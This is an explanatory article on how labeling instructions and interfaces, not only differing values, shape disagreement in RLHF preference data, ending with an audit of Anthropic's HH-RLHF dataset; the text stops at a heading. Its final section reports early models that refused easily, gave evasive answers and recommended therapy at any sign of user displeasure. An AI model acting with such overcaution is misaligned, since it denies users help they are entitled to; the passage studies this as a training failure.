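# How labeling instructions create apparent differences of preference in AI alignment data

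## What a preference label records and why two labels can differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of which answer is better. Developers use it mainly for questions whose answers no program can check, such as how warm a condolence letter should sound or how long an explanation should be. The training data consists of preference labels, each of which records one person's judgment of a single response or a pair of responses. Developers or contractors pay or recruit these people, called annotators, to judge what models write.

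Annotators often disagree, sometimes because they want different things from AI. Two annotators who want exactly the same thing can also give opposite labels if they worked from different instructions. It is often impossible to tell from the finished dataset which of these happened, so the effect of different instructions is easily mistaken for a difference in preference.

### From prompt to trained model

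Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and a model writes two responses. One is three sentences long and advises blotting the stain, dabbing on cold water and dish soap, and blotting again. The other fills a page, with separate advice for wool and synthetic fibers and a warning about bleach. An annotator who has read some guidelines on what makes a good response compares the two and chooses one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual record of this choice contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, so it leaves out the guidelines.

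OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant model, is unusually well documented. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in another set of about 33,000. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one person in one sitting. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting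 too far from the version that imitated the contractors.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This method keeps the same statistical assumptions about how people choose, so mixed instructions cause the same problem.

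During the InstructGPT project, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Pooling the two sets of labels would therefore produce disagreements about risky requests that came from the change in instructions rather than from the contractors' own views.

Outsiders know about this switch only because OpenAI published it. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that a developer and its vendor (the company that recruits, trains, pays and checks the annotators) agree on detailed instructions for every task, and that normally nobody outside the lab sees them. Instructions also normally shift during a contract. In a typical one, worth about $500,000, Lambert says the goals and methods narrow during the first batches, and the developer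 throws away much of that early work.

### What a reward model assumes about disagreement

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of about 1.39 gives 80%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every response's score changes no prediction.

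The formula allows for disagreement only as chance variation because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it treats all annotators as sharing a single preference mechanism. If 80% of annotators choose the page-long carpet answer, the fitted model scores that answer 1.39 points higher and attributes the other 20% of choices to chance. It cannot represent a group of people who like short answers. Under the formula, an even split can therefore only mean that the two responses are equally good.

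Statisticians have loosened this assumption in several ways. One common method multiplies the gap in scores by a reliability number for each annotator, so that a careful annotator follows the shared ranking closely and a careless one chooses almost at random, but it still assumes a single ranking. Other models fit separate scores for separate people or groups, though pairwise choices may not contain enough information to do this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that, when annotators differ, identifying the underlying mix of preferences requires rankings of three or more responses rather than pairwise choices alone. Even then, a "type" of annotator recovered from rankings could be a group of people who share a taste or who were given the same guidelines.

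### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that two people who click at random between two responses will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs and agree on 70. Each chose the left-hand response 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

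The same two people now judge whether each of 100 responses is harmful. Each says yes ten times, and they agree on 90 responses. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. This means 90% agreement on a rare property gives about the same kappa as 70% agreement when both answers are equally common. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it can handle many annotators, missing labels and graded scales.

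This sensitivity to rare answers is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to both corrected measures. The effect is large in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), where annotators said yes to the criterion "Complete" in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.411, but Gwet's AC1, a statistic that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846 on the same answers.

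When annotators choose between model responses, their agreement is usually well short of perfect. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced their training data, whom they had selected partly for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had people relabel pairs from an existing preference dataset and found an alpha of 0.25. The new labels matched the old ones 59% of the time. The original dataset had only one annotator per item, so it could not be used to measure agreement between annotators.

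Low agreement between annotators does not show why they disagreed. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, three annotators compared responses. The three possible pairs of annotators agreed on 61.2%, 49.1% and 62.6% of choices, with kappas of 0.21, −0.02 and 0.23. *AttuneBench* attributes this to genuine differences in preference, and notes that the two people who agreed least were also the furthest apart demographically. With only three pairs, there is a one-in-three chance of that happening by luck. Kappa would also be just as low if those two people had understood the question differently.

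### Five sources of disagreement

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that real alignment labels reflect ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values, among other things. Sorting these causes by where a remedy would have to be applied is more useful for deciding how to handle a dataset with conflicting labels.

1. Wording. The guidelines, definitions, examples or question differed between annotators, or changed partway through.
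2. Interface. The wording was the same but the screen was not: other answer options, another layout, another order of tasks. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, describe an experiment in which five designs of one labeling task produced rates of "offensive language" between 52% and 59%.
3. Vendor. Two companies with identical guidelines can still recruit different people, train them differently and reject different work. A gap between vendors may therefore contain real differences between people as well as differences in procedure.
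4. Unstable answers. The same annotator, shown the same pair again, picks the other response. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite research by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some labels express no preference at all.
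5. Value differences. One person wants the page on carpet fibers and another wants the three sentences, and they go on wanting these things whatever the guidelines, screen or vendor. That persistence is what makes it a value difference.

Wording and interface make up most of what survey researchers call the instrument, which is everything the annotator is told and shown. Ambiguous prompts are not on the list because they make all five causes more likely to produce different labels. Xu and Jurgens observe that the same text can be ambiguous under one formulation of the task and clear under another.

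### How an instrument gets into an answer

In survey researchers' standard account, a person answers a question in four steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues describe these steps in *Background Papers*, written for a seminar on cognitive science and surveys, using the example of a person asked about visits to the doctor in the past two weeks. The person may take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week plus the last one. They may also merge two similar visits in memory, misjudge whether a visit falls inside the period, or leave one out from embarrassment. People can also skip steps or settle on an answer before the question ends.

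In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) found the model still productive but thought it neglected motivation and social pressure. One supplement he recommended is the theory of satisficing, in which people save effort by settling for an answer that is good enough.

*Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) applies this account to labeling. The fit is inexact because a survey asks many different questions, mostly about the respondent, while a labeling job repeats nearly the same question about a series of outside objects. But "which response is more helpful?" is an opinion question, and answers to opinion questions are especially sensitive to the instrument because people often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from whatever cues are available.

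An annotator first has to understand what the instructions ask for. OpenAI's evaluation instructions for InstructGPT define "helpful" partly as not giving "overly long or rambling answers". An annotator who has absorbed that line has a reason to mark down the page-long carpet answer, while one who was given only the word "helpful" may think it just means thorough. A definition in the guidelines may still have no effect, because survey respondents tend to skip instructions and leave definitions unopened, especially when they believe they already understand the term, as nearly everyone does with "helpful".

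At the retrieval step, the annotator recalls information relevant to the choice, such as what bleach does to wool or what the guidelines penalized last time. Examples and earlier tasks influence what comes to mind. Eckman and colleagues report that when a survey question gives only common examples, respondents tend to leave out less common cases, and that labelers sometimes rely too heavily on the examples in their guidelines. If the padded answer loses in every example, annotators will probably look for padding. A dreadful response can also make the next one look better than it is.

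When annotators judge responses, they weigh considerations such as helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and instructions can set those weights. OpenAI's final rule put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. It made an exception when one response was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not for high-stakes subjects such as medical or legal advice. An annotator who follows this rule applies OpenAI's weights even if their own are different.

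Finally, the annotator has to express the judgment on the rating scale provided. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale whose midpoint means "about the same" with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which has no midpoint. An annotator who finds both carpet answers equally good can record that on the first scale but has to favor one on the second, and something trivial may decide which. Developers then usually reduce either scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

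Much of this is still inferred from surveys. Eckman and colleagues offered their claims about labeling as hypotheses, some with early experimental support. In 2024, they knew of no research on whether clearer wording and a lower reading level in labeling instructions improve the labels.

### One set of values, two instructions

In a hypothetical case, instructions alone produce a large difference in labels. All the annotators have the same values, and each compares pairs containing a detailed response and a short one. A developer asks half of them to choose the response that "covers everything the user might need" and the other half to choose the one that "answers the question without wasting the user's time". Annotators pick the detailed response 80% of the time under the first instruction and the short one 80% of the time under the second. The remaining 20% of choices are due to inconsistency,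 which is the same for every annotator.

Two annotators with the same instruction agree when both follow the tendency or both depart from it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two annotators with different instructions agree only when exactly one departs from the tendency, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. In a large pool with equal numbers of labels from each instruction, half of all pairs of labels come from the same instruction and half from different instructions, so overall agreement is 50%. The kappas below are calculated assuming that the detailed response appears on the left half the time, which makes chance agreement on left or right 50%.

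| Labels compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | 68% | 0.36 |
| Different instructions | 32% | −0.36 |
| Pooled half and half | 50% | 0 |

Exactly half the labels in the pool favor detail. This looks like evenly divided public opinion on how long an answer should be, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pool would score the two styles as equal. If the same model were fitted separately to each half of the pool, it would score the detailed response 1.39 points higher in one half and 1.39 points lower in the other.

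The pooled figures would be identical if all the annotators worked from one neutral instruction, but half of them actually preferred detail and half preferred brevity, each with the same 20% inconsistency. If the dataset doesn't record who worked under which instruction, analyzing the labels cannot distinguish the two cases.

Tracking individual annotators doesn't help much in separating preferences from the effects of instructions. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break a label down into the item's true value, the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendency and momentary noise. This improves on treating all disagreement as noise, but the equation has no separate term for the instructions. If each annotator keeps one instruction throughout, its effect will show up as a stable personal tendency. If one instruction favors detail and another favors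 brevity, an analyst would find two types of annotator even if everyone had the same preferences. If the two instructions also went to vendors in different countries, the difference would look cultural.

Changing the instruction would distinguish the two worlds. If the labelers who preferred detail received the other wording, they would prefer brevity in the first world and still prefer detail in the second.

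The two cases need different remedies. If people really differ in what they want, the developer has several views to represent, whether with separate reward models, settings that users control or an explicit rule for compromise. Rewriting the guidelines until everyone agrees would only hide one side. If the labeling instructions produced the split, there is no second view to represent, and the developer needs to decide which of the two questions it meant to ask and revise the instructions to match. Building a personalized model on those labels would mean spending money to preserve a difference that came only from the wording of the instructions.

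Real datasets will often contain both kinds of difference. Survey researchers have the same problem when they compare age groups. According to *Measurement*, a paper on aging and self-reports, a gap between younger and older people's answers can be a true difference, a difference in how the two groups arrive at an answer, or a mix of the two in unknown proportions.

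## Decide whose judgment the labels are meant to express

Whether annotators disagree too much depends on what the labels are for. Suppose two annotators choose opposite carpet answers. If the company wants to enforce its own policy on how long answers should be, either at least one of them has misunderstood the policy or the policy is unclear, and the company needs to fix that. If the company wants to find out how much detail its users like, the same disagreement may be useful information.

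In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), the researchers wanted a wider range of readings, so they drew out annotators' own life experience as the annotators rated how harmful 30 items were. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.066 with this procedure and 0.111 without it, and ratings were more spread out on 20 of the items. Carelessness could also spread ratings out, but the annotators didn't write shorter explanations or spend less time. The result met the researchers' goal, but as the paper points out, it would be a failure for a project in which everyone was meant to apply one standard.

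### Inviting opinions or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation invites annotators to use their own judgment, so the labels work like a very detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to set their own views aside and apply one belief that the developer has written into the guidelines. A researcher studying what people consider hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

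When the aim is prescriptive, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and a developer can address either problem. When the aim is descriptive, disagreement may come from a real difference in beliefs or from a mistake. Röttger and colleagues say that in that case agreement statistics can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the annotators worked.

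Descriptive and prescriptive labeling both take a lot of work to do properly. A descriptive dataset has to represent some population, which can take dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. One toxicity project used 641 annotators and covered only 15 texts. Prescriptive guidelines can run to hundreds of pages and still leave gaps that annotators must fill with their own judgment.

Preference labels can express the annotators' own judgment or that of the people who wrote the rules. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in five countries compared responses according to their own opinions instead of an external rubric. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors worked from OpenAI's rules. Many datasets fall in between. One hate speech project gave its annotators 11 detailed criteria, but one of these was whether a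 post used a "problematic" hashtag, which left annotators to decide what counted as problematic.

### Three sets of instructions for the same posts

Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same posts, in the same order, as hateful or not.

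The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what other people might think. The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and was given a link to detailed guidelines and asked to disregard personal feelings. A control group answered the prescriptive question with a one-sentence definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or someone for belonging to one.

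| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the chance correction to more than two annotators. Chance agreement, calculated from the table, was about 67%, 71% and 68% in the three groups. These rates are close enough that the large gap in kappa must come from differences in actual agreement, not from one answer being much rarer in some groups.

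Because assignment was random, the gap is good evidence that instructions alone can move agreement from very low to high. The agreement levels would not carry over to ordinary data, because the researchers used only posts that had split an earlier set of annotators two to one and put ten men and ten women in each group, both to encourage disagreement. They credit the detailed guidelines for the high agreement. But the control group's prompt also lacked the request to disregard personal feelings, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise from 0.15 to 0.78 came from that request.

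### Different beliefs or different meanings

Röttger and colleagues interpret the kappa of 0.20 as evidence that people hold varied beliefs about which posts are hateful. But nobody told that group what "hateful" meant. One annotator may reserve the word for attacks on ethnic or religious groups, and another may use it for any vicious insult. They would label a nasty post about an ex-boyfriend differently even if they agreed about what Twitter should do with it.

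The control group had a definition, but it used the word "abusive", which is hardly clearer than "hateful". The control and descriptive groups tended to disagree about the same posts. The researchers conclude that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, but the same pattern would appear if some posts were hard to classify under any loosely defined term.

An earlier experiment provides some evidence for each explanation. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 56 people 20 German tweets about refugees and asked whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. Twenty-five participants, chosen at random, saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition.

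Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 on all three questions, and the definition didn't consistently raise it. When the researchers labeled tweets themselves, they reached only 0.38, and their discussions revealed considerable ambiguity in the existing definitions. This suggests that people understood "hate speech" differently. But a person can decide whether Twitter should ban a tweet without settling what "hate speech" means, and agreement on that question was just as poor, which suggests that people's beliefs also differed. Unstable answers could also have contributed.

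Participants who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who didn't. The sample was small, but a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Those who saw the definition also gave the same answer to the hate speech and ban questions in all but 18 of 500 cases, perhaps because they used it to answer both. Someone who received the pooled data without knowing about the definition might have concluded that half the participants cared much less about free speech.

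The low kappas in both experiments probably arise partly because annotators hold different beliefs and partly because they give the labels different meanings. Researchers could separate these causes by writing out several precise definitions, having every annotator apply each one, and then asking which one a platform should use. If annotators agreed on how to apply the definitions but not on which one to use, the remaining disagreement would be about values.

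### Agreement under a rule is not shared values

Labeling instructions can hide real differences of opinion as well as create apparent ones. The annotators whose agreement was 0.78 came from the same pool as those whose agreement was 0.20, and they were assigned to groups at random. There is no reason to think that their private opinions about hateful posts were any closer together. They were given detailed criteria and asked to ignore their feelings, so their agreement measures how consistently they applied someone else's rule. An analyst who treated their labels as an opinion survey would report a near-consensus that probably didn't exist.

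High agreement doesn't prove that annotators used the rule. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) makes this point with two pairs of annotators who labeled 200 sentences as subjective or objective under 12 guidelines. One pair also recorded which guidelines they based each label on. Without that record, no one could tell whether two people who chose the same label had applied the same guideline or had different reasons.

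Disagreement that remains after the guidelines are revised isn't necessarily about values either. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to fix ambiguities, then collected five labels per item. All five labels differed in only about 1% of cases, which the paper takes as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. This is weak evidence, because a guideline with two plausible readings would split annotators into two groups and rarely produce five different answers.

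Even with a fixed rule, the developer has to choose what to ask about it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes, such as a school meal policy and an apartment building's rules on dogs. They asked some people whether an item broke the code. Others saw only a list of the features the code prohibited, such as high sugar content, and said which were present. The researchers counted a violation if any prohibited feature was present. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item under each question.

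The two methods should logically give the same result, but asking about features produced more violations under all four codes, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 points for clothing and online comments. Telling people the context of the judgment did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when accusing someone of breaking a rule. Models trained on the feature answers were worse at predicting people's judgments of violations, by about as much as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been scrambled. A developer who wants a model to judge violations should therefore ask annotators about violations.

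### Three jobs an annotator can have

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) gives three possible reasons why a developer should care what an annotator thinks. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, meaning their decision counts because they represent the public, whether or not the designers think it is correct.

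Each role needs its own question, quality check and way of combining labels. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the carpet answers.

| Role | Suitable question | Quality check | Combining labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Which answer better fits our style policy? | Match with the designers' own labels; agreement between annotators | One winner per pair |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, which answer would remove the stain more safely? | Agreement between annotators with relevant knowledge | Usually one winner per pair |
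| Evidence about a community | Which answer would most users prefer? | How well the annotators represent or know the community | Share choosing each answer |
| Authority | Which kind of answer should the assistant give? | Whether the annotators are a random, representative group | A rule people can accept as fair, such as majority vote |

An annotator who likes long answers but thinks most people don't could truthfully choose the page-long answer under the authority question and the three-sentence answer under the community question. A dataset that mixes these wordings will contain disagreements that one person could have produced alone.

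Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI wrote that it was "aligning to our preferences". He classifies Anthropic's early work as evidence because it let annotators interpret helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves. He argues that extension and authority cannot be combined, because screening annotators for agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. Evidence and authority can sometimes be combined. For example, a jury's verdict counts both because juries tend to be right and because jurors are chosen at random.

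Vague instructions cause what Coyne calls fragmentation. InstructGPT's contractors had to check outputs to "ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless", and someone reading only that line might apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. He thinks this may partly explain the low agreement between annotators that is common in RLHF data. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements and calls for research on how instructions affect how annotators approach the task.

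He chooses a role by asking what would make an answer right. A medication dose is correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone thinks, so the labels should be evidence about facts. Offensiveness depends on what a community finds offensive. Where no standard settles the answer, he chooses between extension and authority. He favors extension for an assistant's tone, because the company is entitled to design its own product, and authority for politically controversial topics.

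One objection to the authority role is that the developer hires the annotators and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them alone. The comparison holds only if the developer accepts results it dislikes, and outsiders usually cannot check that.

### Who decides when the principles run out

Even a developer with a clear set of principles leaves many decisions to annotators. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare this latitude to the discretion of judges. They ask of each principle which of two responses fits it better, or whether it favors neither, and sort the pairs into three cases:

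- Consensus: at least one principle favors a response, and no principle favors the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favor different responses.
- Indifference: no principle favors either response.

A list of principles settles the label only when the principles all favor the same response. In one annotated example, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One response asks whether it would help to consider how belief could be good for the friend, which fits the principle "balance both sides". The other asks how the user wants to persuade the friend, which fits "be helpful". The annotator chose the first response, but the list doesn't specify which principle takes priority.

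Buyl and colleagues propose four measures of how annotators use this freedom. "Arbitrariness" is how often they choose against a consensus. "Supremacy" is how often they side with one principle over another when the two conflict. "Priority" turns these results into one score per principle, using the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses. "Discrepancy" is how much two annotators, human or machine, differ in how they rank the principles.

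They applied the measures to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Neither came with a full list of principles, so they borrowed 21 from another project and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which response fit each one. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Human labels contradicted a consensus among the principles 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14% to 20% of the time in the Peking data. When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked high, while helpfulness ranked low.

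The annotators were not working from those 21 principles, so 28.9% is not the rate at which they behaved arbitrarily. The figure also includes any errors by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored below 1% on the same measure, largely because its own judgments defined the consensus. Helpfulness ranked low partly because that part of the data focused on avoiding harm.

The Peking data show how much an apparent ranking of values can depend on the question labelers are asked. The rankings from the general preference labels and the helpfulness labels had a discrepancy of 25.6%, meaning they put roughly a quarter of the pairs of principles in opposite order. The discrepancy between the general and safety rankings was 32.1%. The general labels came from a separate release of the dataset, so other differences may have contributed.

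When labeling principles conflict or don't favor any response, someone has to decide. Razeghi (2026) notes in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that the decision may come from the annotators' instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the way a developer combines labels, and that the final labels don't show which. OpenAI's rule that truthfulness and harmlessness come first settled many conflicts before its evaluators saw them. Where a developer sets no such rule, annotators set their own priorities. That is a defect in a prescriptive dataset, but the purpose of a descriptive dataset is to collect those priorities.

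### Choosing a purpose and writing it down

These choices are easiest to make before anyone writes the guidelines.

1. Say what the labels will be used to do. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) starts every labeling task by asking how people will use the system trained on the labels. "Improve the model" is too vague. "Make answers follow our length policy" and "learn how much detail users want" are specific enough to lead to different designs.
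2. Split up broad judgments. "Which response is better?" mixes accuracy, length, tone and safety, and Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality that needs a different role.
3. Choose a role for each part. If the labels are supposed to represent anyone beyond the developer, name that population.
4. Match the question, definitions and annotators to the role. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, works through a project on hatred of sexual minorities. To capture diverse views, he suggests a broad definition, a question that begins "In your opinion" and a five-point scale. To build a moderation system, he would use precise rules and reference examples for the difficult cases.
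5. Decide who settles conflicts and gaps. In a prescriptive project, write the priority rule and give annotators a way to flag cases that it doesn't cover. In a descriptive project, tell them that the balance is theirs to strike.
6. Decide in advance what disagreement will lead to. In a prescriptive project it should trigger retraining or a revision of the guidelines. In a descriptive one, keep the individual labels, and don't remove annotators merely for being in the minority.
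7. Publish the purpose with the exact prompts and the individual labels. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend disclosing prompts and intended uses. This would be a change from current practice: according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

For the carpet question, the written purpose could be short: "These labels apply our policy that household answers should be brief unless safety requires more. They are not evidence of what users prefer. Annotators should ignore their own taste in length, and we treat disagreement among them as a fault in the policy or their training."

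Renaming the dataset later doesn't change that purpose. Labels collected under the brevity policy contain almost no information about who would have liked the longer answer, so reanalysis can't recover it. If an existing dataset has no written purpose, the original instructions are the best evidence of what its labels express.

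## Trace which instructions produced each label

Labeling instructions usually change during labeling, and the finished dataset may not show whether a label came before or after a change. An audit matches each label to the instructions its annotator was following at the time.

For every version, the auditor needs to recover:

1. The full wording, including pop-up text, linked examples and any guidance the developer sent by email or chat.
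2. The dates when annotators used it. If the labels have no timestamps, the model that wrote the responses can narrow the range, because developers replace their models as a project goes on.
3. The labels it governed.
4. The annotators who worked under it, identified by code numbers if not by name.
5. The prompts and responses those annotators saw.
6. Anything the developer did between the annotator's click and the stored label, such as reversing it or dropping weak preferences.

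The auditor can then count how many annotators and prompts appear under more than one version of the instructions. If the same people judged the same prompts under both versions, comparing their labels gives a fairly direct estimate of the wording's effect. If every annotator and every prompt appears under only one version, no analysis of the existing labels can separate the effect of the wording from the effects of the people and prompts. The auditor should keep labels with an unknown version marked as unknown.

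### Two instructions in Anthropic's data

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected for its early assistant models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes two labeling tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked a model for help with any text-based job, and at each turn they had to "choose the more helpful and honest (i.e. better) response". In the red-teaming task, workers tried to provoke bad behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and had to "choose the more harmful (i.e. worse) response".

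A click therefore meant approval in one task and disapproval in the other. A worker who thinks AI should never help with robberies would still click on the robbery plan when red-teaming, so the red-team labels have to be reversed before the two sets are combined. Early on, Anthropic asked red-teamers to pick the *less* harmful response while they tried to provoke harmful ones, which confused some of them and led to errors. If any labels from that period stayed in the data and Anthropic reversed them along with the rest, they now mark the more harmful response as the better one.

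The public data has four subsets. The counts below come from *CLHA* (2024), a paper on a training method, and the other details come from Bai and colleagues.

| Subset | Workers chose | Source of the responses | Training comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, base | More helpful | Anthropic's first assistant model | 43,835 |
| Helpful, rejection sampling | More helpful | Best of several drafts (usually 16), as scored by a reward model | 52,421 |
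| Helpful, online | More helpful | Models trained with RLHF and updated roughly weekly | 22,007 |
| Harmless, base | More harmful | Anthropic's first assistant model | 42,537 |

About 74% of the comparisons come from the helpfulness task. That share reflects how Anthropic scheduled the work, and nobody chose it as the right balance between helpfulness and safety. The schedule also changed the mix of instructions over time. The online stage, which lasted about five weeks, had no red-teaming, so an analyst who plotted the pooled labels by date could mistakenly conclude that workers had come to care less about harm.

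### What the short version of the instructions leaves out

The detailed guidance blurs the difference between the "helpful" and "harmful" tasks. The helpfulness task linked to a page of expanded instructions, which told workers that the AI should never condone obviously bad or illegal behavior and that "if it's asked for help with something highly inappropriate, it should politely refuse". A worker who read that page could prefer a refusal in the helpfulness task where one who read only the pop-up might not. The page also warned about invented web addresses, yet workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. An auditor therefore can't assume that annotators followed a rule just because it was in the instructions.

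Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular workers a Slack message with more advanced suggestions. One was to ask the model for important information and "view factual inaccuracy as harmful". Before reading this, a red-teamer could reasonably have thought that a polite answer with a factual error was harmless. Bai and colleagues don't give a more exact date for the message. Anthropic also discussed difficult cases with these workers on Slack as they came up, and its answers were instructions too.

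The labels also depend on how Anthropic processed workers' choices. The interface let workers show how strongly they preferred a response, and the expanded instructions told them to use the middle buttons when two responses were equally good or bad. Anthropic then dropped every comparison with the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight, so the dataset makes workers look more decided than they were. In the online stage, workers from Upwork could also edit a response, and Anthropic stored the edited version as preferred to the original. Bai and colleagues estimate that this affected less than 10% of the online data.

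Different mixes of people also worked under the two instructions. About 30 "select" workers received high-priority tasks regularly, while a larger group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly and mostly did red-teaming. In an anonymous survey, 89% of the 28 select workers who responded were under 45, compared with 59% of the 115 respondents from the larger group. If someone could attach ages to the labels, older workers' labels would probably come disproportionately from red-teaming, and the effect of the instructions could look like a generational difference in attitudes to harm.

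Some people probably worked under both instructions, because Anthropic often invited red-teamers to switch to the helpfulness task if the content upset them. With internal records, Anthropic could compare the same person's choices in each task. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* notes that the public data contains only aggregated preferences, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

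The prompts differed even more than the people. Workers in the helpfulness task mostly asked ordinary questions, while workers in the red-team task mostly asked for something harmful. The gap grew during each conversation because the response a worker chose became part of the conversation. Helpfulness conversations tended to improve from turn to turn, and red-team conversations tended to get worse.

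Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of the two kinds of comparison, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. Models trained only on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at predicting which response was less harmful, and models trained only on harmlessness labels did much worse than chance at predicting which was more helpful. These results don't isolate the effect of the instructions' wording, because the prompts also differed between the two kinds of comparison.

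The red-team instruction also shaped the models Anthropic trained. Because workers always picked the worse response, the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a good answer to a harmful request. Models could easily learn to refuse, and refusals scored well. Some early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which Bai and colleagues attribute to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Anthropic later tried feedback from AI systems in *Constitutional AI*, partly to get rid of evasive answers. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an independent audit of HH-RLHF, found that training on it can produce exaggerated caution that varies across demographic groups. These results don't show that the workers liked evasive answers.

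### Hidden context

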